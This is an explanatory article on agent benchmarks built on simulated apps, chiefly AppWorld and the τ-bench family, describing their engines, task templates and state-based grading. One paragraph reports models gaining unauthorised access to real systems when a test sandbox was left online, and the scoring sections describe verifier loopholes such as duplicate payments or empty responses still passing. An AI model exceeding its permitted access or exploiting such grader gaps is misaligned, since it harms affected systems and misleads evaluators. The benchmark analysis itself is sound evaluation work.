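# Benchmarks for tool-using agents in simulated apps: AppWorld, its relatives, and what task-completion scores measure

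## Simulated apps, supervisors and tool-using agents

Benchmarks for tool-using agents test whether a language model can complete tasks in software, such as sending a payment, returning a shirt or tidying a playlist. Many run on simulated apps, which are working imitations of everyday services, filled with invented people and their data. Harsh Trivedi and colleagues released a widely used example, AppWorld, in 2024. It imitates nine services, including Amazon, Gmail, Spotify and the payment app Venmo, and each task is an errand the model does for an invented person. Once the model reports that it has finished, a program checks the apps' data to determine whether the errand succeeded. The τ-bench family of benchmarks is similar but adds a customer, played by a second language model, with whom the agent has to talk. The main result for both is a completion score, the percentage of tasks that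 pass. How to interpret this score depends a good deal on what the agent had to do and the resources it had.

### Agents, scaffolds and environment state

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. It becomes a language agent when software around it, called the scaffold, carries out the actions it writes, shows it the results and asks for the next action. The scaffold also supplies the prompt and keeps the history of the run. Wolfe's *Agent Evaluation* describes an agent simply as a language model that uses tools autonomously in a loop. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses "scaffold" and "agent harness" interchangeably, but usage is loose enough that Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) tries to define the terms.

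In the AppWorld literature, "API" (application programming interface) usually means a single named operation of an app, such as logging in or sending a payment. A program can call the operation with arguments, such as the recipient and amount of a payment. A tool call is one use of such an operation. The model writes the name and the arguments, the scaffold passes them to the app, and the app's reply goes back to the model as text.

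Some calls only read data, while others change the environment state, which is everything stored in the apps' databases at a given moment. *ProST* (2025), which trains small models on AppWorld, reports that the benchmark has 457 APIs and 101 database tables, with about 370,000 rows describing around 100 invented people. Graders check the state because an agent's own account of its work can be wrong. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight, when the outcome that matters is whether the database contains a reservation.

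Scaffolds differ widely, and some of them change the task. Most AppWorld scaffolds leave the agent to find the passwords and log in to each app. In *MintAct* (2026), the agent is told that it is already logged in everywhere and that login calls waste turns, which removes a stage from every task. The scaffold in *PORA* (2026) rejects an entire block of code if any of it changes data before the agent has finished the reading that the task requires. *ProST* divides the work among three agents, which plan, write code, and criticise the code when the coding agent gets stuck. A completion score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, so two scores for the same model are hard to compare without knowing what each scaffold did.

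### Function calls and code

Agents commonly act either by calling functions or by writing code. A function-calling agent names an operation, fills in its arguments in a fixed format, and waits for the reply. In the simplest version, it makes one call per turn. A code-writing agent produces a short Python program, which may contain many calls along with loops, conditions and arithmetic.

Many AppWorld APIs return results in pages of a few entries each. To total an account's transactions, the plain function-calling agent requests and reads one page at a time, and every page ends up in its history. The code-writing agent can request the pages in a loop that stops at the first empty one, add up the amounts and print only the total. Its variables also persist between turns, so it can store a login token once and reuse it.

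The line between function-calling and code-writing agents has blurred a little. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, compared both on a variant of AppWorld in which the agent must sometimes ask its user a question. Their function-calling agent can send any number of calls in a single turn, but it must set all the arguments before any replies come back, so a call that depends on another call's result still has to wait for a later turn. Before starting the task, this agent must also read short descriptions of the APIs and list every one the task might require, a step the code-writing agent does not need.

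With Claude Opus 4.7 as the model, the code-writing agent completed 48.6% of the tasks and the function-calling agent 27.3%. With GPT-5.5, the figures were 41.8% and 24.2%. But with DeepSeek v4 Pro, on tasks that mixed several reasons for consulting the user, the function-calling agent scored one point higher, at 18.6% against 17.6%. The two agents also had different prompts and worked examples, so these results don't isolate the effect of the action format, but they do show how much a score can change when the underlying model stays the same.

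### What "supervisor" means in AppWorld

In AppWorld, the supervisor is the fictional person who assigns the task. The standard prompt, which *ProST* reproduces, begins "I am your supervisor" and then gives that person's name, email address and phone number, followed by the task.

AppWorld also uses the word "supervisor" for one of the two helper apps it has alongside its nine everyday services. The `supervisor` app holds the invented person's details, and the app description that *DRACO* (2026) includes in its prompt lists these as personal information, account credentials, addresses and payment cards. The agent also reports completion through this app, by calling `complete_task`. If the task is a question, such as how many songs are in a queue, the agent includes the answer in the call. It can also give up by setting the call's status to "fail". The other helper app, `api_docs`, lets the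 agent look up which operations exist and how to call them.

"User" or "client" would describe the role of AppWorld's supervisor better, and Chen and colleagues gloss the term as "user". In AI safety, human oversight means that a person watches what an AI system does and can correct or stop it. AppWorld's supervisor doesn't watch the agent or approve its actions. Under the standard prompt, the agent must make every decision itself and may not ask anyone for clarification or confirmation. Chen and colleagues' variant lets the agent message the supervisor, and a language model replies from a prepared set of questions and answers, but only the agent can start the exchange.

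### One errand from start to finish

CAMEL-AI's *Live Talk on "AppWorld"*, which announces a talk by Trivedi, gives the sample task "I owe money to friends on Splitwise. Pay them on Venmo." Splitwise is an app for recording shared expenses and who owes whom. The walkthrough below is based on how AppWorld agents work in published prompts and transcripts, but it does not record an actual run, and the people, debts and details of the checks are invented.

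Say the supervisor is Nora Feld. Her Splitwise account shows that she owes $18.00 to Omar, $42.50 to Priya and $12.00 to Lena. Her phone contacts list Omar and Priya as friends and Lena as a colleague.

The agent starts with the two-sentence instruction and Nora's contact details. It does not yet know which operations Splitwise offers, so it asks the documentation app for a list and then for the full entry on each operation that looks useful. A sample transcript in *Pushing the Limits of LLM Tool Calling* (2026) includes the entry for fetching account passwords. It gives the operation's name, a one-line description, an empty list of parameters and the form of the reply, which is a list of account names with their passwords.

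Next, the agent calls that operation in the supervisor app, picks out the Splitwise and Venmo passwords, and logs in to both apps. Each login returns an access token, a string of characters that later calls must include as proof of identity. Tasks require this stage so regularly that *Agent Memory Distillation* (2026) instructs its agent to make it the first subtask of every plan.

Now the agent can read the debts. If Splitwise returns them in pages and Priya's is on the second, an agent that stops after the first page will miss it without seeing any error. The agent must also work out who counts as a friend. Under the instructions in AppWorld's prompts, words such as "friends" refer to people in the phone's contacts, so the agent has to log in to a third app, the phone, where it finds that Lena is a colleague. It then has to find Omar and Priya on Venmo, and a name from Splitwise isn't enough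 because it needs an email address or user number that identifies the right person. The worked plan in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) has a separate subtask for this, in which the agent searches the Venmo contacts for one named person and saves her user ID.

The agent sends $18.00 to Omar and $42.50 to Priya. A careful agent reads the transactions back to confirm them. The agent then calls `complete_task` with no answer, because the task was not a question. It must make this call. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent up to 50 turns in an AppWorld evaluation and counts a run as a failure if the agent reaches the limit without marking the task complete, regardless of what it has done by then.

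The grader runs only at this point. It compares the databases before and after the run. In Nora's case, it would check that there are two new Venmo payments with the right recipients and amounts, and no changes that the task did not call for, such as a payment to Lena. An agent might also record on Splitwise that the debts are settled. Nora did not ask for this, but many people would want it, so the task writer has to decide in advance whether the checks allow it.

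Nora's errand is longer than most. According to *ProST*, the average AppWorld task involves 1.8 apps, 9.8 API calls and about 50 lines of code.

The hard part is often working out whom to charge and how much. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) describes an AppWorld task in which the agent must read a $119 electricity bill and request each roommate's equal share on Venmo, with the supervisor also paying a share. There are three roommates, so the agent should request $29.75 from each. The unmodified model passed in 6 of 16 attempts. In one failure it found only one roommate and requested $59.50, half the bill. With extra material in its prompt, the model passed 10 times, and in one failed attempt it found all three roommates but requested $31.25 from each. Two further versions combined the extra material with additional training, each using a different training method. One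 passed all 16 attempts and the other passed none. In the paper's example of the latter, the agent repaired its faulty API calls and computed $29.75 correctly, but sent the requests to the supervisor's siblings. In each of the failed runs described here, the agent submitted its work as finished.

### Why the apps are simulations

Earlier tests of tool use gave the model a request and a set of function descriptions, then compared the call or calls it wrote with a list of expected ones, so they didn't need an app. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* made this comparison efficient for thousands of functions by parsing each predicted call into a syntax tree, which breaks the call down into the function and its arguments, and checking the tree. The method works well and needs few resources when one call can satisfy the request, such as a request for the weather in a named city.

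Checking calls against a fixed list works badly for Nora's debts. An agent can pay Priya and Omar in either order. It may search the contacts by name or download the full list, and it may make a mistake, read the error message and recover. A fixed list would mark most of these runs wrong. It can also pass a run that should fail, because nothing executes the calls. A payment with the right name and amount would match the list even if the access token had expired and the app would have refused it. In a stateful simulation, the data change as the agent acts, so the grader can check the result and ignore the route. Chen and colleagues describe AppWorld's checks this way, as tests on the databases before and after the run that allow several valid solutions. The Berkeley leaderboard now includes stateful, multi-step tests alongside the older kind.

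Money is the obvious obstacle to using the real Venmo. Sixteen correct attempts at the electricity bill would have sent three real roommates a total of 48 payment requests, and a task that pays debts would have spent real funds each time. Privacy is another obstacle, because a realistic errand needs a mailbox, a contact list and a payment history, and researchers who want others to repeat their test would have to share some real person's. Live services also can't be reset. After one successful run the debts are gone and the next agent faces a different task, whereas in a simulation the experimenter can restore a copy of the database. This matters even more in training, where a limited pool of tasks means that the model must revisit the same ones many times, as *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) points out. Simulations can also be cheaper to run. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon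 Tool-Using Agents* (2026) chose a travel-planning benchmark partly because the local sandbox costs nothing to run, whereas API fees on the open web were prohibitive.

Live services also change over time. XLANG's *OSWorld*, a benchmark in which agents operate a real desktop computer, has 369 tasks, eight of which depend on Google Drive. In July 2025 its maintainers warned that these eight might fail during set-up because of changed network addresses, and they allowed evaluators either to configure them by hand or to leave them out. Two published scores may therefore cover slightly different sets of tasks.

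A simulation keeps an agent's mistakes away from real people only as long as its sandbox stays closed. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that models gained unauthorised access to real systems after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left an evaluation environment connected to the internet. Those were cybersecurity tests rather than everyday tasks, but an agent that writes code for simulated apps also runs that code on a real computer. The sandbox in *MintAct* therefore blocks Python's network modules and all direct file access, so the agent can reach data only through the apps' own operations.

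## How the simulated worlds and their tasks are built

AppWorld's engine is the software that runs the simulated apps and stores their data. It must also reject requests that the real services would reject, since otherwise an imitation of Venmo, for example, would not be useful for testing. The benchmark itself is a set of tasks that agents attempt inside the engine.

### AppWorld's engine

The nine everyday apps are Amazon, Spotify, Venmo, Gmail, Splitwise, the to-do list Todoist, the note-taking app SimpleNote, a phone and a file system. The phone holds contacts, text messages and alarms. These apps and the two helper apps together offer 457 APIs. Chen and colleagues, who include some of AppWorld's original authors, put the number at more than 475. The engine may have grown since the first count, or one of the figures may have two digits swapped.

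According to *ProST*, 1,780 unit tests cover 98% of the engine. A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of software with known inputs and checks the result, for instance that a login with the wrong password fails. Coverage is the share of the code that the tests run, but a test can run a line of code without checking everything the line does. AppWorld papers also use "unit tests" for the checks that grade an agent's work. Those are separate programs that belong to particular tasks, and they could be badly written even if the engine had no bugs.

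*Position* (2026), which uses AppWorld in its experiments, notes that the invented people have relationships such as family and roommates. A task can therefore mention "my brother" and leave the agent to find out who he is. The database holds about 3,700 rows per person, although many rows must describe things like products and songs.

Much of the difficulty comes from calls that need the result of an earlier call. The logins in Nora's errand are the clearest example. Other dependencies involve several apps. In one task that Chen and colleagues adapted from AppWorld, a friend called Chad has emailed the supervisor some questions about workouts, and the supervisor wants to reply with a saved workout note attached. The agent has to find the note in SimpleNote, export it as a file, find the draft in Gmail, attach the file and then send the email. Another task asks for a phone alarm a few days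 before a flight. The departure time is in a confirmation email, so the agent has to read it in Gmail and work out the alarm date before it can set the alarm.

Tasks need about ten APIs on average and as many as 26, according to *Position*. An agent that got each call right 98% of the time, with independent errors and no recovery, would complete about 82% of ten-call tasks and 59% of 26-call tasks. Real agents do recover, particularly when the app returns an error message, but they are less likely to notice a call that succeeds with the wrong person's email address. *ProST* found that small models with standard training made more errors in the middle subtasks of a run than in the logins at the start or the completion call at the end, which suggests that the dependencies specific to each task are harder than the routine ones.

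### From template to task

AppWorld builds its tasks from scenarios, which are templates with placeholders. Chen and colleagues give the example "Buy me {color} shirt in {size} size on Amazon", with the placeholders in braces. Each scenario has a generator, a program with three components called setup, evaluation and solution.

Setup chooses one of the invented people as supervisor, fills in the placeholders, and changes a copy of the base database to suit the task. If the task calls for a medium blue shirt, for example, setup might make sure that Amazon has one in stock. Since setup changes only the copy, it doesn't affect the data for other tasks.

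Evaluation checks a list of assertions, which are statements about the data that must be true at the end of the task. For the shirt task, they might require one new order in the supervisor's account for an item of the right type, colour and size. The assertions also compare the databases to check for unwanted changes, as the next section explains.

The solution is a program that carries out the task through the same APIs the agent has. When it runs from the initial state, the result must pass every assertion. This check catches mistakes such as a shirt that is out of stock, an operation that doesn't exist, or an assertion that no sequence of calls could satisfy.

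A working solution proves that a task can be passed, but not that its instruction is clear. The same people write the instruction, the assertions and the solution, so all three tend to share one reading of the task. For example, "my recent orders" could mean orders from the last week or the last month. If the
solution and the assertions both assume a week, the solution will pass, but an agent that reasonably assumes a month will fail.

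A task with a known solution can still be hard for a model. To collect successful runs for training, *ProST* had Llama 3.3 70B attempt 147 AppWorld tasks 20 times each, at different settings. The model succeeded in 1,034 of 2,940 attempts. For the rest, the researchers added abstract instructions in plain language, which produced another 1,396 successes. For the last 510, they gave the model pseudocode, an outline of the solution program in ordinary words, and it still failed 96 times.

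One template usually yields three tasks. The shirt scenario might call for a medium blue shirt for one supervisor, a large white one for another and a small red one for a third (these values are invented). The logic is the same each time but the accounts, passwords, products and prices differ, so an agent that passes one task by luck may fail another. AppWorld therefore reports scenario goal completion, the share of scenarios in which every task passes, alongside the share of individual tasks that pass.

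Templates also mean that a test set contains fewer distinct problems than tasks. An agent that misunderstands how Amazon handles sizes is likely to fail all three shirt tasks, so those failures are closer to one piece of evidence than three.

### The four sets of tasks

The full design has 250 scenarios and 750 tasks. *ProST* describes 105 training tasks, but adds in a footnote that only 90 actually load. *Explore More, Drift Less* gives the sizes as they now stand:

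| Set | Tasks | Scenarios, at three tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| Train | 90 | 30 |
| Development | 60 | 20 |
| Test-normal | 168 | 56 |
| Test-challenge | 417 | 139 |

The four sets contain 735 tasks in total, though *ProST* could load only 57 of the development tasks, leaving out one scenario. Developers can train agents on the training set and tune them on the development set, while the two test sets are for reporting results. Test-normal has 56 scenarios, so one scenario moves the scenario score by 1.8 percentage points, and small differences between agents on that score mean little.

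Test-challenge includes apps that do not appear in training, so an agent has to learn how to use them from their documentation during the run. This matters more for a small model trained on the 90 training tasks than for a large commercial model that nobody has trained on AppWorld. The commercial model has no practice with any of the apps, beyond worked examples in its prompt and any AppWorld code or transcripts in its general training data, so the difference between familiar and unfamiliar apps is much smaller for it.

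The training set is small because tasks take a lot of work to create. Even modifying an existing scenario took Chen and colleagues about six hours. *ProST* made no new training tasks, because creating and validating them requires support from the environment that is hard to set up. Because the training set is small, *Explore More, Drift Less* made 32 attempts at every task in each of its 90 training steps, or 2,880 attempts per task.

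### The τ-bench family

AppWorld's supervisor gives the whole instruction at the start and says nothing more. People who contact customer service rarely do that. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), whose name is short for tool-agent-user, is built around the conversation. It has two domains, an online shop and an airline. Each has a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy that the agent must follow. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent never sees. The customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

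In one task, the model simulating the user plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more, and she wants to know both amounts. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tell her both figures, and process the return. The instructions also describe her as in debt, sad and "very brief", which changes how she talks but not what the agent should do.

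These details are meant to leave only one correct final database, because the grader compares the result with a single expected one. If Mei had no stated preference, the simulated customer might choose the return in one run and the exchange in the next, and an agent that did exactly as she asked could fail. To find such gaps, Yao and colleagues drafted each instruction, ran an agent on it, read the transcript and revised the wording, repeating this until they saw no ambiguity. They also ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked every task with a low or zero success rate. This is a good way to find tasks that are unfairly hard, but it is less likely to catch tasks that agents could pass for the wrong reason.

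The policy is the other main addition. In one airline example, a customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids. But the policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and the customer booked 21 hours ago, so the agent can offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one. The tools enforce some rules, for example by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply other rules itself. The free baggage allowance, for instance, depends on membership tier and cabin class, and the agent has to calculate how many bags to charge for and enter the number.

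τ-bench has a much smaller world than AppWorld. The shop has 15 tools and 115 tasks, and the airline has 13 tools and 50 tasks. The agent receives the policy and all the tool descriptions before the conversation starts, so it doesn't have to search for operations as it does in AppWorld. Yao and colleagues wanted "the simplest possible database schemas, APIs, and policies" and preferred running a few careful tasks many times to having a large number of tasks. Repetition matters more here because the customer's wording varies between runs. It is also the basis of their measure pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed.

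#### Customers with tools

In τ-bench, only the agent can change anything. This works for refunds but not for phone repairs in which the support agent has to talk the customer through the settings. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools. The agent can look up an account and switch on roaming, but only the customer can read the phone's status bar or turn off airplane mode. The customer has 30 tools on the simulated phone, and the agent has 13 tools of its own.

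The telecom tasks come from a generator whose parts resemble AppWorld's. Each small fault has an initialization that causes it (such as switching on airplane mode), a solution that removes it, and an assertion that the phone now works. Barres and colleagues sorted the faults into 15 groups so that faults in the same group exclude each other or are alternatives. The generator takes at most one fault from each group and combines them. It then checks that the combined solution works and that the problem persists until the last step, which shows that every step is necessary. This produced 2,285 tasks, from which the researchers selected 114 to balance problem types and numbers of faults.

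Combining faults makes tasks easy to produce and gives precise control over their difficulty, but it can also make them strange. In six of the 114 tasks, a customer who can't send picture messages has nine separate faults to fix. The telecom database has only four customers, nine phone lines and five plans.

Giving the customer tools seems to make the simulation more reliable. When the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the model playing the customer can check the simulated phone instead of inventing an answer. Annotators found mistakes by the simulated customer in 8 of 50 telecom conversations, compared with 20 of 50 for the shop and 47 of 100 for the airline. Mistakes that made the task impossible appeared in 3 of 50 telecom conversations and 6 of 50 shop conversations, a difference too small to establish much.

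Barres and colleagues also measured how much harder the task becomes when the agent must work through the customer. They compared the normal conversation with a version in which the agent had a written summary of the problem and all the tools, including the customer's. The success rate was lower in the conversation, by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini. Those models are old now, but the comparison is fair because both conditions used the same faults.

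#### Bank documents and spoken calls

Sierra, the company behind the τ-bench family, released τ³-bench in March 2026. Harbor's packaged version, *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026), has 375 tasks across the shop, airline and telecom domains and a new banking knowledge domain. The three older domains had 279 tasks in τ²-bench, so most of the other 96 are probably banking tasks.

In the older domains, the policy fits in the prompt, but the bank has 698 documents covering 21 product categories, with about 195,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They include product details, such as fees and interest rates, and internal procedures for disputed charges and lost cards. Sierra reports that a task draws on 18.6 documents on average. Some tools aren't in the agent's list, and the agent can find out about them only by reading the documents.

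This makes the bank's tasks more like AppWorld's, where the agent also has to discover what it can do. AppWorld's documentation app returns a structured entry for each operation the agent requests by name, whereas the bank's agent has to find the relevant passages in ordinary prose. When the bank's agent fails, the cause may be the search, its reading of what it found, or its later actions.

τ³-bench also moves the conversation to speech. *τ-Voice* extends τ²-bench to full-duplex agents, which listen and speak at the same time, and adds realistic audio. Since the underlying tasks have the same kind of checkable outcome, researchers can compare an agent's results in speech and in text directly. An agent that mishears an order number now fails for a reason that has no counterpart in the written version.

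### Phone settings and scripted users

AppWorld's dependencies come from logins and data scattered across apps, while those in Apple's ToolSandbox come from phone settings. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) describes 34 tools for things like contacts, messages, reminders and weather, some of which work only when the right setting is on. For example, a user might ask to send a text message without mentioning that mobile service is off. The call returns a connection error, and the agent has to turn on the service and try again. In a harder version, the phone is also in low battery mode, which the user doesn't mention either, and the agent has to turn that off before it can turn on mobile service.

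On tasks with such dependencies, some larger models did worse than smaller ones. GPT-4 scored 69.2 out of 100 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 82.6, while Claude 3 Opus scored 74.5 and the mid-sized Claude 3 Sonnet 84.5. Lu and colleagues traced this to parallel calls. The larger models tended to turn on the service and send the message in the same step, before the first call had taken effect. GPT-4o scored 84.0, so size alone wasn't the problem. A benchmark in which calls never depend on each other would have missed this error, or even rewarded it as efficient.

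ToolSandbox also has tasks that the agent can't complete because the designers removed a necessary tool. One requires the current time, which no available tool provides. The agent should say that it can't complete the task, and it scores zero if it makes up a time and continues. AppWorld can't include such tasks because each task must have a solution program that passes the task's checks.

Like τ-bench, ToolSandbox uses a language model to play the user. At first the model was given only the user's goal, and it made something up in 12.4% of conversations. Adding a list of what the user does and doesn't know, along with some sample conversations, reduced this to 7.0% and cut failures to follow instructions from 6.2% to 0.8%. The need for such careful writing by hand limits how far the benchmark can grow. Two specialists produced all 1,032 scenarios, one writing them and the other playing the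 agent to check that they worked.

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard avoids invented answers by not using a model to play the user. Gorilla, the Berkeley project that runs the leaderboard, announced its third version, BFCL v3, in September 2024 and included tests that last several turns. LLM Stats' *BFCL-v3* lists 1,000 test cases in areas such as vehicle control, trading, travel booking and file management. The user's messages are fixed in advance and sent one after another, so every agent gets the same messages and a simulated user's mistakes can't cause a failure.

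Chen and colleagues point out that a scripted user can't respond to what the agent does. If the scripted messages are "Book me a flight to Rome" and then "Now add a checked bag", an agent that asks which day the user wants to travel will get the message about the bag. The design works when each message contains everything the agent needs, but it can't reward an agent for asking a good question. The prepared answers in Chen and colleagues' own variant of AppWorld fall between a fixed script and a user who can respond freely.

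### Events that do not wait for the agent

In all the designs so far, the apps stay the same while the agent decides on its next call, however long it takes. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Meta in which time keeps passing while the agent thinks. It simulates a smartphone with 101 tools and 12 apps, including email, chat, a calendar, shopping and cabs. New messages can arrive at set times or a set interval after another event, whatever the agent is doing.

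In one Gaia2 task, the agent must message the colleagues the user is meeting that day to ask who should order the cab, and order it itself if nobody answers within three minutes. In another, the agent arranges for the user to view a property with a friend called Kaida, and must update the calendar if she writes back to suggest a different property or time. An agent that does the first steps correctly but doesn't follow up will fail. *ARE* (2025), the paper on the platform that runs Gaia2, contrasts this design with Vending-Bench, where time moves only when the agent acts and new events, such as customers' purchases, arrive in a batch every simulated morning.

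The simulation's clock keeps running while a model generates its answer, so time-sensitive tasks test speed as well as judgement. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had the best overall score in Froger and colleagues' tests, at 42%, but failed on these tasks. Speed depends partly on hardware, so the same model on faster machines could meet a deadline that it would otherwise miss. Froger and colleagues correct for outages and rate limits, but not for ordinary slowness, which a real user would also notice.

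Gaia2 has 800 scenarios that people wrote, spread over ten versions of the phone's contents. Another 320 come from repeating 160 of these, each under two changed conditions. In the noise condition, tools fail at random or change the form of their arguments, and irrelevant messages such as spam arrive during the run. In the other condition, other agents replace some apps, and the main agent has to send them requests in words because it can't call those apps' tools itself.

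Gaia2's designers tried artificially combining three or more skills in one scenario but gave up because the tasks felt unnatural and the results were hard to interpret. This is some reason to be cautious about τ²-bench's tasks that chain several faults together, although phone faults are easier to combine believably than errands. Gaia2's standard agent makes one tool call per step, so the benchmark doesn't test the loops and calculations that make code useful in AppWorld.

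### What the designs leave out

These agents call named operations and receive structured replies, so they don't have to find buttons, wait for pages to load or dismiss pop-ups as a human user would. OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, does test these skills, and has to deal with live services as a result. τ-Voice makes the conversation more realistic but doesn't change the tools. The simulated apps also have lighter security than real ones. AppWorld's agent can read every password in one place, whereas a real payment might need a code sent to the user's phone. Lu and colleagues list compulsory confirmation and authentication among the things that ToolSandbox doesn't cover.

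The other people in these simulated worlds hardly react to the agent. When an AppWorld agent requests $29.75 from each roommate, none of them pays, refuses or asks what it is for. Gaia2's Kaida can reply, but her reply was written before the run began, so a rude message would get the same answer as a polite one. The τ-bench customers do respond to what the agent says, but they are the people the agent is there to help, so there is still no third party who might object, such as a roommate disputing a bill. These customers are also simpler than real ones. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that τ²-bench doesn't explicitly model the gap between an expert and a novice, which is a large part of technical support.

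The software also stays the same. AppWorld's documentation describes the same 457 operations in every run, whereas a real app might rename a button or withdraw an operation overnight. Gaia2's noise condition comes closest to real change, but it alters individual tools at random rather than redesigning an app in a way that makes a whole set of habits obsolete. ToolSandbox does depend on a few live web services, such as weather, and the ToolSandbox paper describes this as a flaw because it makes results harder to reproduce. Stability lets research groups compare scores, so it would be odd to expect a benchmark to give up much of it.

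Lasting consequences are missing for a similar reason. Each AppWorld task starts from a prepared copy of the data, and nothing carries over to the next task, so an agent never has to work with a calendar it muddled earlier or write to a friend it has already annoyed. Every mistake also counts the same, however much harm it would do. An agent that pays Priya twice fails one task, as does one that leaves a required comment off the payment, but only the first mistake would force a real Nora to ask for her money back.

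## How task completion is scored

AppWorld and τ-bench both check the apps' data after the agent stops. AppWorld runs assertions written for each task, while τ-bench's shop and airline domains compare the whole database with a single expected result. The two methods can score the same run differently. Some tasks also need a grader that reads the transcript, the record of the agent's messages and calls, because the final data can't show everything that matters.

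Each method evaluates one attempt at one task. Researchers combine the results into a score, and what the score measures depends on how they combine them.

### Assertions on the final state

An AppWorld run passes only if all of the task's assertions hold. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), which reports training models on the benchmark, describes them as checks on both the final state and the agent's response.

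Some assertions check for the change the supervisor wanted, such as a new payment to Omar. Others check for collateral damage, which is any change to the environment state that the task did not call for. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, calls these requirements the postcondition (what must be true at the end) and the frame condition (what must stay the same), terms borrowed from the formal specification of programs.

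A frame condition, which requires a run to leave everything outside the task unchanged, is hard to write out in full because an agent could wrongly change almost anything. AppWorld's tests largely avoid this problem by checking which tables the run changed. The tests for a task about Venmo payments can then reject any run that alters the table of emails, without a separate assertion for each possible mistake.

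In one task that Abrich examined, the agent must send Venmo requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a work dinner. The tests check which tables changed and whether the agent edited or deleted any existing request. They then match each new request to its recipient's expected share. The agent can find the coworkers by any method and send the requests in any order. But the tests never count the new requests, so a run that sends one of them twice still passes. AppWorld's own guide for task authors recommends this kind of count.

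### Comparison with one expected database

In τ-bench's shop and airline domains, each task stores the write actions (calls that change data) that a correct agent would make. An agent passes only if its final database matches the one these actions produce. For Mei Davis, the customer with the water bottle, the only correct write is a call that returns the bottle and refunds her credit card. The agent can look up any number of orders, since reading changes nothing, but any additional change to the data fails the task. This method needs no separate check for collateral damage.

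The agent must also tell the customer what she wanted to know. Yao and colleagues define the reward as r = r_action × r_output, where r_action is 1 if the database matches and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required text. The task fails if either factor is 0. In Mei's case, the messages must contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes the two parts as a database rate and a communication rate, which help to separate wrong actions from missing information.

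Matching strings is fast and gives the same result every time, but it is crude. An agent that tells Mei she would save "about $54" fails. One that wrongly quotes $141.64 gets credit for the second figure, because "141.64" contains "41.64". The rule doesn't depend on who the customer is, so Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, could apply it unchanged to conversations between an agent and real people.

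Assertions and whole-database comparison can disagree. Suppose a database holds only Nora's Venmo payments, her Venmo balance and the charges to her bank card. She asks the agent to pay Omar the $18 she owes him, and the reference solution pays from her balance. One agent pays by card instead, and another pays from the balance but sends the money twice.

| Stored data | At the start | Reference solution | Agent pays by card | Agent pays twice |
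|---|---|---|---|---|
| New payments to Omar | None | $18 | $18 | $18 and $18 |
| Venmo balance | $50 | $32 | $50 | $14 |
| New card charges | None | None | $18 | None |

Suppose the task has two assertions, that there is exactly one new payment and that it sends $18 to Omar. The card payment satisfies both, and Nora never said where the money should come from. Whole-database comparison rejects it because the balance is $50 instead of $32. Both methods reject the double payment, but the assertions do so only because the first requires exactly one payment. If it required at least one, the run would pass even though Omar received $36.

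Assertions therefore tend to be too lenient, since they miss whatever the task writer forgot to check, while whole-database comparison tends to be too strict. *OpenApps* (2025), which tests agents on the screens of simulated apps, takes the stricter approach. It compares the complete state of the apps with a target state, and criticises checks that look only for one particular change.

Abrich suggests that a similar comparison could replace AppWorld's separate checks for unwanted changes, but notes two problems. Some fields, such as the time of a payment, legitimately vary between correct runs, so the grader has to ignore them. Some tasks also have several valid end states, as Nora's does. τ-bench avoids the second problem by using detailed customer instructions. In a τ-bench version of Nora's task, these would specify that she wants to pay from her balance. This makes the grading fair, but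 it also removes most tasks in which an agent could reasonably choose between several good results.

Whole-database comparison can also pass an agent that hasn't handled the request when the correct response is to change nothing. If the airline's policy forbids what a customer wants, the expected database is the same as the original, so an agent that does nothing will match it. The text check catches this only if the task requires the agent to say something specific. Abrich cites an audit that found τ-bench passing empty responses on some tasks.

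### Assertions for phone repairs

τ²-bench's telecom domain uses assertions instead. Barres and colleagues list five kinds of check that a τ²-bench task can use, and telecom tasks use only functions that test the final state, for example whether the customer's phone has the service status "connected". This suits repairs, because the customer mainly wants a working phone. But a test of the connection can't detect other changes. If an agent restores service and also turns on roaming that the customer didn't need, the run will pass unless an assertion covers roaming.

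Different versions of the benchmark describe the rule differently. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a version for the UK government's evaluation software, says that a telecom run must make the required tool calls correctly and end in the desired state. This is stricter than the rule in Barres and colleagues' paper, since an agent could fix the phone without making every expected call. GPT-5 scored 93.9% on telecom in the Inspect version and 95.8% on the official leaderboard. That gap is smaller than the standard error of 2.3 points, so any difference in the rules had little visible effect on this model, though it could matter more for an agent that often finds unusual solutions.

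### What the final state cannot show

A final-state check can't detect whether an agent read private data, because reading doesn't change the database. While paying Omar, an agent could open every email in Nora's mailbox and get the same result as an agent that opened only the apps it needed. This gap matters for AppWorld because every agent can get the passwords to all of the supervisor's accounts.

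For the same reason, wasted calls don't affect the score. An agent that finds Omar with one search passes, and so does one that downloads the whole contact list ten times, if it finishes within the turn limit. A real service might charge for the extra calls or block the account.

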